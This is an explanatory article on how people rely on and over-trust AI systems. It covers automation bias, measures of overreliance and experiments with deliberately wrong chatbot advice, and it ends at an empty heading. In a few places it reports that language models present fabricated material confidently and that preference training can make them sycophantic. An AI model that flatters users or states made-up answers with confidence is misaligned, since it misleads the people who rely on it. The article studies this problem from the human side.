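# How people use and over-trust AI systems, and whether human-computer interaction has been absent from AI research

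## What human-computer interaction studies, and what it means to rely on AI

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the field that studies how people use computers and applies the findings to system design. Human factors is an older discipline, part engineering and part psychology, that studies how people operate machines such as aircraft and control rooms. Researchers in both fields have long studied when people should rely on a machine and when they actually do. They now study the same question for AI systems that draft documents, suggest diagnoses and write software, sometimes making mistakes that users miss.

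In January 2026, for example, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case about the advancement of legal fees, told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations. The cited cases existed, but the brief misdescribed the law in them. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its pilot of an AI search tool, which he used to help draft and condense arguments. He had delegated citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. A day after the defendants objected, he acknowledged that he had revised the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases.

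The lawyer and his firm apologised and asked the court not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. The court fined him $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but did not penalise the firm, as Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a growing number of American judges disciplining lawyers who filed AI-generated text without vetting it.

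In HCI terms, the Delaware lawyer *relied* on the tool, and since its output was wrong, he *overrelied* on it. The filings do not show whether he *trusted* it, which is a separate question.

### What the two fields measure, and what AI researchers measure

Human factors began with the study of trained operators doing a known job, such as a pilot using an autopilot. Its researchers measure workload, attention and how reliably an operator spots a fault, since a missed fault can bring down an aircraft. HCI began with computers that almost anyone might use for almost anything, and its researchers more often build several versions of an interface and compare how people behave with each. The two fields overlap, and much of the HCI work on AI starts from definitions that human factors researchers wrote for autopilots and industrial controllers.

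AI researchers typically test models without users, on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the results, and the score is the share the model gets right. This is a sensible way to compare two models, but a score of 90 per cent doesn't show what happens when a lawyer or a nurse works with the model, because that also depends on which answers the person accepts. In 1997, the human factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley noticed a similar slant in writing on automation, most of which concerned sensors, controls, software and how to implement the automated functions.

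### Reliance, right and wrong

Reliance is a behaviour in which a person adopts a system's output or leaves a task to it. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the common definition of overreliance as adopting a wrong output or delegating a task that should not be delegated. They add that overreliance is usually unintentional.

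For the first part of that definition, a small table holds the basic vocabulary. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, sets it out in much this form:

| | The person accepts the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance (Liao's "appropriate non-reliance") |

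Appropriate reliance therefore means both accepting an AI system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Its user accepts 80 of the right answers and replaces the other 10 with mistakes of her own. Of the 10 wrong answers, she accepts five and corrects five. She finishes with 85 right answers, five fewer than if she had accepted everything, because she lost 10 right answers through underreliance and gained only five through her corrections. The comparison would favor her review if accepting a wrong answer did far more harm than rejecting a right one, as may be the case with an invented quotation in a court filing.

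Real cases give a lopsided view of this table. When a lawyer files a fabricated quotation, an opponent finds it and a judge writes an opinion, but usually nobody complains when a lawyer rejects a correct AI answer and reaches a worse one. Court records can therefore establish that skilled people sometimes over-rely on AI, but researchers need experiments to learn how common this is and whether it is more common than the opposite error.

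The table also doesn't show that a person may accept an AI's answer because she had already reached it herself. Many experiments therefore use the judge-advisor design, which *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) traces to research on how people take advice from one another. The participant, called the judge, first answers a question alone, then sees advice from a person or an AI system, and then gives a final answer. By comparing the two answers, researchers can distinguish people who changed their minds after seeing the advice from people who agreed with it all along.

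All this assumes that somebody knows the right answer and that people either accept an output or reject it. Liao points out that these assumptions come from an earlier kind of AI, systems that sorted cases into categories. A chatbot user may adopt a paragraph and edit it, or keep only an idea from it. The Delaware correction was partial reliance of this kind, since the lawyer dropped the punctuation and kept the claim. The right answer can also be hard to define. Liao gives the example of a job applicant who has an AI system write a cover letter. The applicant wants it to persuade, the employer wants it to be factual and transparent, and rival applicants may care about fairness. The table is still useful for thinking about such uses, but filling in its cells takes judgement.

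### Why trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Later work on AI still draws on this review.

Lee and See place trust within a sequence borrowed from social psychology. A person forms beliefs about a system, perhaps from using it or from gossip. Those beliefs produce an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the action. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because other factors can intervene. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves.

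People can also rely on an AI system without trusting it. Someone in a hurry may paste in an AI's answer despite doubting it, because she doesn't have an hour to check it. Eckhardt and colleagues give the example of a criminal court judge using COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge may distrust COMPAS after bad experiences with it but still base a sentence on its score, because there is no alternative or because using the score shifts responsibility to someone else.

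That case is hypothetical, but *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that found something similar. In a simulated flight task, 80 undergraduates had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while also watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. These participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. Afterwards they underestimated the accuracy of its recommendations, putting it at about 82 per cent on average when it was 94 per cent. Yet on the six occasions when its recommendation contradicted the other instruments, they followed it 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

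An estimate of accuracy is a belief, and trust may involve more than belief. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow bad advice only because they think too highly of its source. The joystick task needed constant attention, and participants could act on the aid's message faster than they could read a gauge. This seems a likely reason they followed it, although the experiment did not isolate that effect. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people do, and lowering people's opinion of a system may not stop them from following it.

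### How much trust is the right amount

Lee and See argue that trust should be calibrated to what the system can do, rather than be as high as possible. People over-trust a system when their trust exceeds its capability, and distrust it when their trust falls short. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

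Calibration on its own is a weak safeguard. A user may know, correctly, that a model is right nine times in ten but have no idea which answers are wrong. Her trust is well calibrated on average, but it doesn't help her judge any particular answer. Lee and See address this with two further terms. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust varies with differences in capability, and *specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. A lawyer whose trust has high specificity might let an AI tool shorten a paragraph but never let it supply a quotation. Specificity is harder to achieve with general-purpose systems, if Ibrahim and colleagues are right that their versatility can create an illusion of competence at everything.

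### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology predates the current terms and still appears throughout the literature. *Use* means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is underreliance, the neglect or underuse of automation. Writers on AI policy now generally say "misuse" to mean deliberate harm, such as a cyberattack, so the older sense can mislead modern readers.

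Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 checks, and an alarm always detects it but also goes off in one per cent of healthy cases. The operator will hear about 100 false alarms for every real one. Ignoring the alarm is then correct about 99 times in 100, but an operator who learns to ignore it will eventually ignore a real fault. The underlying problem is in the design, because whoever set the alarm's threshold did not allow for how rare the fault is.

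The fourth term, *abuse*, is when designers or managers, who may never operate the system themselves, automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, which matters for assigning blame. An organisation that gives an employee more AI output than anyone could check has made overreliance likely before the employee starts reading. This also matters for policy. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers, observes that calls for human oversight of AI make users the last line of defence against its failures.

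### Automation bias and complacency

Researchers describe two overlapping habits behind overreliance, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking an automated system less when it has usually worked, as when a lawyer stops opening the cases an AI tool cites because the last fifty citations were fine. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over other evidence. The lawyer shows it if she opens a case, sees that it reads differently and still uses the tool's version. Researchers long treated the two separately, until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed them together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed one model for both. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

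Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The Delaware brief looks like an error of commission. A lawyer who overlooked a damaging precedent because the AI search did not return it would be making an error of omission.

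Skitka's flight task also measured omission. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while participants who never had one missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, however, the group with the aid did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses to the other group's 83.68. Reporting only one of these results would give a false picture of how automation affects people.

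### Language models, preference training and agents

Most of this vocabulary comes from the study of machines with a narrow job. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers by making these predictions one piece at a time. It can therefore respond to nearly any request in fluent prose, whether or not the answer is true. Ibrahim and colleagues note that models present fabricated material in the same confident language as fact, which removes one of the cues people use to judge a human adviser.

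Developers then adjust the model with preference training. People, or other models used in their place, compare answers and pick the better ones, and developers train the model to produce more answers like those. This makes models much more helpful, but it can also give them other traits that appeal to the raters, such as a confident tone or a readiness to agree. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

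An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own, such as editing files or running commands. A chatbot user can read an answer before using it, but someone who gives an agent an afternoon's work gets back a finished product and perhaps a long log of steps, any of which may contain a mistake. Relying on an agent is mostly delegation, the second part of the definition of overreliance, and the user has to decide how much to rely on it before there is any output to judge.

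## How overreliance is measured

Most experiments on reliance use the judge-advisor design, in which participants answer a question before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found this design in 20 of them. But researchers calculate reliance from these answers in several ways, so the same answers can look like heavy overreliance or very little, depending on the measure.

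Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees the AI's answer to each, and may then change her own. At first she is right on 70 and the AI is right on 80. The cases fall into four groups:

| | Cases | What she does after seeing the AI's answer | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | Switches in 16, holds firm in 4 | 16 |
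| Only the person right | 10 | Switches in 6, holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

She finishes with 80 right answers, ten more than she managed alone and the same as if she had always taken the AI's answer. If she had picked the right answer every time she and the AI disagreed, she would have scored 90.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure is the agreement rate (or agreement fraction):

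*Agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers = 92 ÷ 100 = 92%*

This overstates the AI's influence, because she had already given the same answer as the AI in 70 of those cases before she saw it. The switch fraction leaves them out:

*Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the two first disagreed = 22 ÷ 30 = 73%*

When the answers are numbers, researchers can also measure how far a person moved:

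*Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

Someone who values a house at 200,000, sees an AI estimate of 300,000 and settles on 250,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it in full gives 1. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because there is no gap between them. In the yes-or-no example, every disagreement gives either 0 or 1, so the average is again 73%.

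None of these measures shows whether she was right to switch. Her final score would be 88 if 20 of her 22 switches were good and two were bad, but 72 if 12 were good and ten were bad. Raees and Papangelis therefore class agreement and switching as measures of reliance, not of appropriate reliance.

### Which wrong answers to count

To measure overreliance itself, researchers look at the cases where the AI was wrong. In the example there are 20, and her final answer matches the AI's wrong answer in 16 of them, or 80%. In ten of those 16, however, she had made the same mistake before the AI gave its answer. If a researcher drops the cases where she was already wrong, she accepted six wrong outputs out of ten, or 60%. Eckhardt and colleagues describe both definitions in the literature. Raees and Papangelis give a formula with yet another denominator, all the cases where the person and the AI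 first disagreed, which brings the figure down to 20%. Underreliance changes with the denominator too:

| What the researcher divides by | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases where the AI was wrong (for underreliance, right) | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |
| The same, but only where the person first disagreed with the AI | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% |
| All first disagreements | 6 ÷ 30 = 20% | 4 ÷ 30 = 13% |

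Overreliance appears sixteen times as common as underreliance in the top row, but one and a half times as common in the bottom row. A figure for overreliance is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator, and studies that use different denominators can't be compared directly.

Which figure to use depends on the question. A hospital that wants to know how many of an AI's errors get past its doctors needs the 80% figure, because the patient suffers whether or not the doctor made the mistake first. A researcher who wants to know how the AI affected the doctor's judgement needs the 60% figure. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue for leaving out cases where the person's first answer already agreed with the AI's, because it matters ethically whether the AI led a person into an error or she could not have solved the problem anyway.

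Leaving these cases out could hide a harm, because an AI that confirms a wrong answer may stop a person from catching a mistake she would have found on a second look. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning less. To detect an effect like this, an experiment would need a comparison group that rechecks its answers without AI, which the standard formulas do not require.

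### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues use two measures instead of one. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

*RAIR = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right = 16 ÷ 20 = 80%*

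*RSR = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where only the person was right = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%*

Perfect reliance would give 100% on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always followed the AI's advice would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignored it would have the reverse. The person who always followed it would get 80 answers right, the same as the person in the example, despite behaving quite differently. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) warns that researchers often conflate reliance with the quality of the final decisions.

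Reporting both figures is useful because a change to an AI system can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The size of both effects was very uncertain (the drop in RSR was somewhere between 1 and 25 per cent), but a single combined score could have hidden them.

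Neither RAIR nor RSR means much alone. Schemmer and colleagues measured both in a study of 200 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Among participants who saw only the AI's verdict, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues read the low RAIR as substantial underreliance, and the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The second conclusion seems too generous. An RSR of 71.9% means that people switched to the AI's answer 28.1% of the time when it was wrong, almost as often as when it was right (29.6%). This suggests that they were reluctant to change their answers more than able to tell good advice from bad. There were also so few reviews that each participant's two scores rested on only about four cases each.

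### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

A person can follow an AI too often, or follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two errors in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They were responding to a contradiction in the usual definitions. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet in several such experiments most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they followed it too much.

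Their method compares the person with an ideal decision-maker, who sees her first answer, the AI's answer and the case itself, and always makes the best choice between the two answers. In the example it works like this:

1. The *baseline* is the better of the person alone and the AI alone, which is 80.
2. The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. If every case contains enough information to show who is right, this is 90, so combining the two can add at most ten right answers.
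3. The ideal decision-maker takes the AI's answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements, or 67%. The person took it in 22, or 73%, so she over-relied slightly.
4. An ideal decision-maker who had to take the AI's answer 22 times would accept all 20 of its right answers and two wrong ones, and would score 88.

The *reliance loss* is the share of those ten possible right answers lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Here it is (90 − 88) ÷ 10, or 0.2, so persuading her to follow the AI a little less often would recover at most two of the ten. The *discrimination loss* is the share lost by following it in the wrong cases, here (88 − 80) ÷ 10, or 0.8. Most of her shortfall therefore came from failing to tell good advice from bad, though she did better than chance, since a person who switched in 22 of the 30 cases at random would average about 77 right answers.

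The result depends heavily on what she could have known. Suppose nothing in a case reveals whether she or the AI is right. The AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so her best policy is to take its answer every time. She took it in 22, so she now *under*-relies, even though her answers haven't changed. Guo and colleagues can't observe how much information a real case contains, so they estimate the benchmark from the data. Their main method gives an upper bound, and they checked their conclusions against a more cautious estimate.

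They applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI of roughly their own ability. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little, and most of the loss was discrimination loss. On that evidence, a designer would gain more by helping people spot the AI's likely errors than by lowering their general trust in it.

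An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people don't get better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the paper cautions against taking the overall gain as evidence that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

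### Measuring reliance in a conversation

All these formulas need a distinct piece of advice, and all except the agreement rate also need the user's first answer, a known correct answer or both. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that ordinary use of a language model often supplies none of these. A user may talk with a chatbot for an hour, and the model may influence how she frames a problem before she has formed an answer. She may accept only part of an output, or there may be no agreed right answer, as Liao pointed out. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to classify someone who accepts a model's argument but not the recommendation it supports. Under the switch fraction, she would count as not relying on the model, although the model may have changed how she thinks.

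When there is no known correct answer, researchers can study something other than whether people accept advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* looks at which AI adviser people choose when the advisers' decisions and reasoning match their own values to different degrees. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a model's text a user adopts, and tracking whether she opens its sources or asks follow-up questions. They also propose judging reliance by its outcome, so that overreliance would mean relying on a model and not getting the result one wanted. This would work without a known correct answer, but it doesn't separate poor judgement from bad luck. A person who follows sound career advice and then loses her job in a recession would count as having over-relied.

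Ibrahim and colleagues also answer critics who doubt that overreliance on language models is common. They say the evidence is thin partly because researchers lack valid measures. That is a good reason to build the measures, but until they exist, it is as hard to show that overreliance is widespread as to show that it is rare.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in what people do during a chat. They recruited 77 participants from two universities and gave them three tasks: ranking survival items by importance, summarising an article and planning a trip. Each participant worked with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the researchers planted plausible errors in its answers. They used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and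 pauses. They scored overreliance by how far the planted errors affected the final work, then grouped similar stretches of behaviour and compared them with the scores.

They linked five patterns to high overreliance:

- copying and pasting often, usually whole sections with little editing
- skipping a careful reading of the task at the start
- returning to the model's answers again and again
- moving around the page coarsely, towards prominent or predictable areas
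- hesitating over a wrong answer, perhaps asking a follow-up question, and then accepting it anyway

Participants with low overreliance read the task carefully first, worked more independently once they had verified an answer, and often edited what they pasted.

Liu and colleagues hope that software could use such signs to step in while a person is still working, before there is a final score. Their study doesn't yet show that this would work. Every task contained planted errors, so heavy copying nearly always meant copying some of them. If the model were right, heavy copying might be efficient, and a warning would only get in the way. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits tight enough to make it necessary, which probably encouraged copying. They still needed planted errors with known corrections to decide who had over-relied.

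### How realistic the experiments are

An exact formula can't rescue an experiment that resembles nothing outside the laboratory. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, a review presented at CHI, the main HCI conference, argue that research on reliance largely overlooks the need to reproduce realistic decisions. The review covers 56 studies, according to the summary in CHI 2026 map's *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*

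Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their own set used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. About 45 per cent set tasks outside the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. The tasks included classifying birds, completing mazes and judging hotel reviews, along with some medical and criminal justice decisions. Most of the studies measured single encounters, so they provide little evidence of how people's reliance changes as they get to know a system.

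The stakes are usually small as well. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) explains that researchers use payments partly to give participants the motives of the people whose roles they are playing. Schemmer and colleagues paid a base of €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision, a much weaker incentive than a lawyer's fear of a court sanction.

It is unclear which way this biases the results. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth more to them, and rely more on AI in tasks where they lack expertise. Both findings suggest that experiments with poorly paid amateurs exaggerate the overreliance of motivated professionals. But researchers can only measure overreliance when the AI is wrong, so they need it to give plenty of wrong advice. A participant whose AI is wrong half the time, as in the hotel review experiment, may have more reason to stick to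 their own answer than a professional whose tool seldom fails. Until researchers test more professionals on their own work, the percentages are safer for comparing conditions within an experiment than for estimating how often people over-rely on AI in their jobs.

Of the 22 studies, 13 reported a measure they called overreliance and only eight reported underreliance. This imbalance may partly explain the impression that people mostly err by relying on AI too much.

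### Why a trust questionnaire is a weak substitute

Asking people how much they trust or rely on a system is easier than recording their decisions, and 20 of the 22 studies included questions about participants' perceptions alongside the behavioural measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, which means the questionnaire accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour (the square of the correlation). Some of the rest is surely noise in both measures, but a researcher who used the questionnaire in place of the behaviour would misjudge many individuals.

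Questionnaires can also miss a difference between groups. In the hotel review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues showed some participants which words had influenced the AI's verdict. These participants had a RAIR of 38.9%, against 29.6% for those who saw only the verdict, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Yet both groups gave almost the same ratings to statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", averaging 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. These ratings describe the system as a whole, but people decide case by case whether to rely on it.

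Even if a questionnaire predicted exactly how often a person followed an AI, it would not show whether the advice she followed was right. In the 100-case example, a person who switches 22 times could finish with anywhere from 72 to 88 right answers, and finding her actual score requires checking her recorded decisions against the correct answers.

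## How people decide whether to accept an AI's answer

A person can reasonably accept an AI's answer that turns out to be wrong. If the model is usually right and a mistake would do little harm, checking every answer would not be worth the effort. The measures of overreliance do not distinguish between careless and reasonable acceptance of a wrong answer. Judging the decision requires knowing how sure the person was of their own view, how likely the AI was to be wrong, how harmful a mistake would be, and how much work it would take to find it.

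A person's own answer should affect how much she trusts the AI's. Suppose she is 70% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question and thinks the AI gets 90% of such questions right. If both figures are accurate and the two make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 66 questions in every 100. The AI will be wrong on three of those 66, or about 5%, and on seven of the 34 where they disagree, or about 21%. When they disagree, she should still prefer the AI's answer to her own, but she has much more reason to check it.

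### When checking pays

A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

*p × d × L > c*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would find the error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking. If *p* is 0.05, *d* is 0.6, *L* is 100 and *c* is 5, a check prevents an expected loss of 3 but costs 5, so it isn't worth doing. If the true chance of error is 0.15, the same check prevents an expected loss of 9 and is worth doing. Checking becomes worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds about 8%, so in the yes-or-no example she should check only when she and the AI disagree.

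The rule simplifies by assuming that finding an error avoids the whole loss and that checking never leads someone to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Few people do this arithmetic in their heads, so the rule is more useful for working out what went wrong when somebody accepts a bad answer.

Suppose a person accepts an AI's answer because she thinks it has a 5% chance of being wrong, and it turns out to be wrong. If the chance really was 5%, her decision was sound, because one answer in 20 will be wrong and a reasonable person will accept some of those. If the chance was 15%, she misjudged the risk, and better information about the AI's errors might change what she does.

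A lawyer may also know the risk exactly and still not check the AI's answer, because the loss falls on someone else. Suppose 80 of the 100 units of loss from an error would fall on her client and 20 on her. Even at a 15% error rate, a check saves her an expected 1.8 units and costs her 5. Telling her how often the AI is wrong won't help, since she already knows, but a fine might, because it moves some of the loss back to her.

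The chance that a check will catch an error matters just as much. If the AI's mistakes are so plausible that a check finds only one in five, checking isn't worthwhile even at the 15% error rate. It may then be best not to use the answer and to admit to not knowing, if that is possible.

### Saying "I don't know" when an AI offers an answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how often people decline to answer a question. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, without seeing its name. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the model would make up an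 answer, and it was wrong almost every time.

In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model the questions, but it failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. Study 1b and the later studies instead used wrong answers that the model had produced earlier. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Every question in Study 3 came with a reminder of these payments. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically.

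| | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
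| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every study. When Marcoccia and colleagues pooled the participants who had no money at stake, they found that correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. They measured confidence only in Study 2, where it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale without money at stake, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with money at stake. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, listed a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% next to the accuracy and confidence figures, but the 44% comes from Study 1b. The confidence scores come from Study 2, where only 17% of answers without AI were "I don't know".

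The drop in accuracy is more worrying than the drop in "I don't know" answers. Participants with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led them to answer some questions wrongly that they would otherwise have got right. The drop in "I don't know" answers is harder to interpret when no money was at stake, because participants then had little reason not to guess.

When money was at stake, participants could expect to gain by answering only if their answer was more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, participants with AI answered correctly 16% of the time, answered incorrectly 76% of the time and declined to answer 8% of the time. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for participants without AI.

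In Study 3, the money reduced the number of times people asked for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. In Study 4, it doubled the share of correct answers among people who saw advice, but that share was still only half that of people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" answers, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three studies.

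The researchers argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people had reason to expect, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on everyday questions may reasonably expect a right answer about a film. This is more plausible given the researchers' own test of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

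Experiments with rigged advice can therefore show that a plausible wrong answer is enough to stop people from saying "I don't know", and that they often can't tell it is wrong, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, where the advice is usually better. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. If it does, much of the change would be an improvement, since people would be replacing "I don't know" with right answers.

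### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, mixed right and wrong AI advice to study *cognitive surrender*, their term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person uses a tool, such as a calculator, to help with their own reasoning.

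Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used puzzles for which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give right answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others.

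Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reports that in the first experiment, people working alone solved about 46% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it gave the right answer and about 31% when it gave a wrong one. They consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. Once they had opened the chat, they followed over 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones.

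These figures show that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, but not that access to the chatbot was bad for them. Right answers raised their score by 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by 15. If people behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, access would improve their average score as long as the chatbot was right more than about 38% of the time. Shaw told Dolan that cognitive surrender is not the same as irrational use of AI, and that AI can improve judgement in many settings.

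The word "surrender" also describes a state of mind, but the experiments mostly recorded answers. A participant who copied the chatbot's answer without thinking would look the same in the data as one who decided that a puzzle wasn't worth two minutes of work. Some evidence suggests that thinking made a difference. People who enjoy effortful thought and people who scored higher on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) rejected more of the wrong answers, while people who generally trusted technology more accepted more of them.

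In the third experiment, half of the participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, still less than half, compared with 20% for the others. This difference is much larger than the one Marcoccia and colleagues got from money alone, perhaps because the feedback also showed participants that the chatbot made mistakes. Because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

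The Algorithmic Bridge notes that the experiments used GPT-4o, now an old model. The model's age matters less than it would in a test of its ability, because the researchers decided when it would be wrong. But unlike many real questions, each puzzle had a single right answer that a patient person could work out, so checking had a good chance of finding an error.

### Following a robot past the exit

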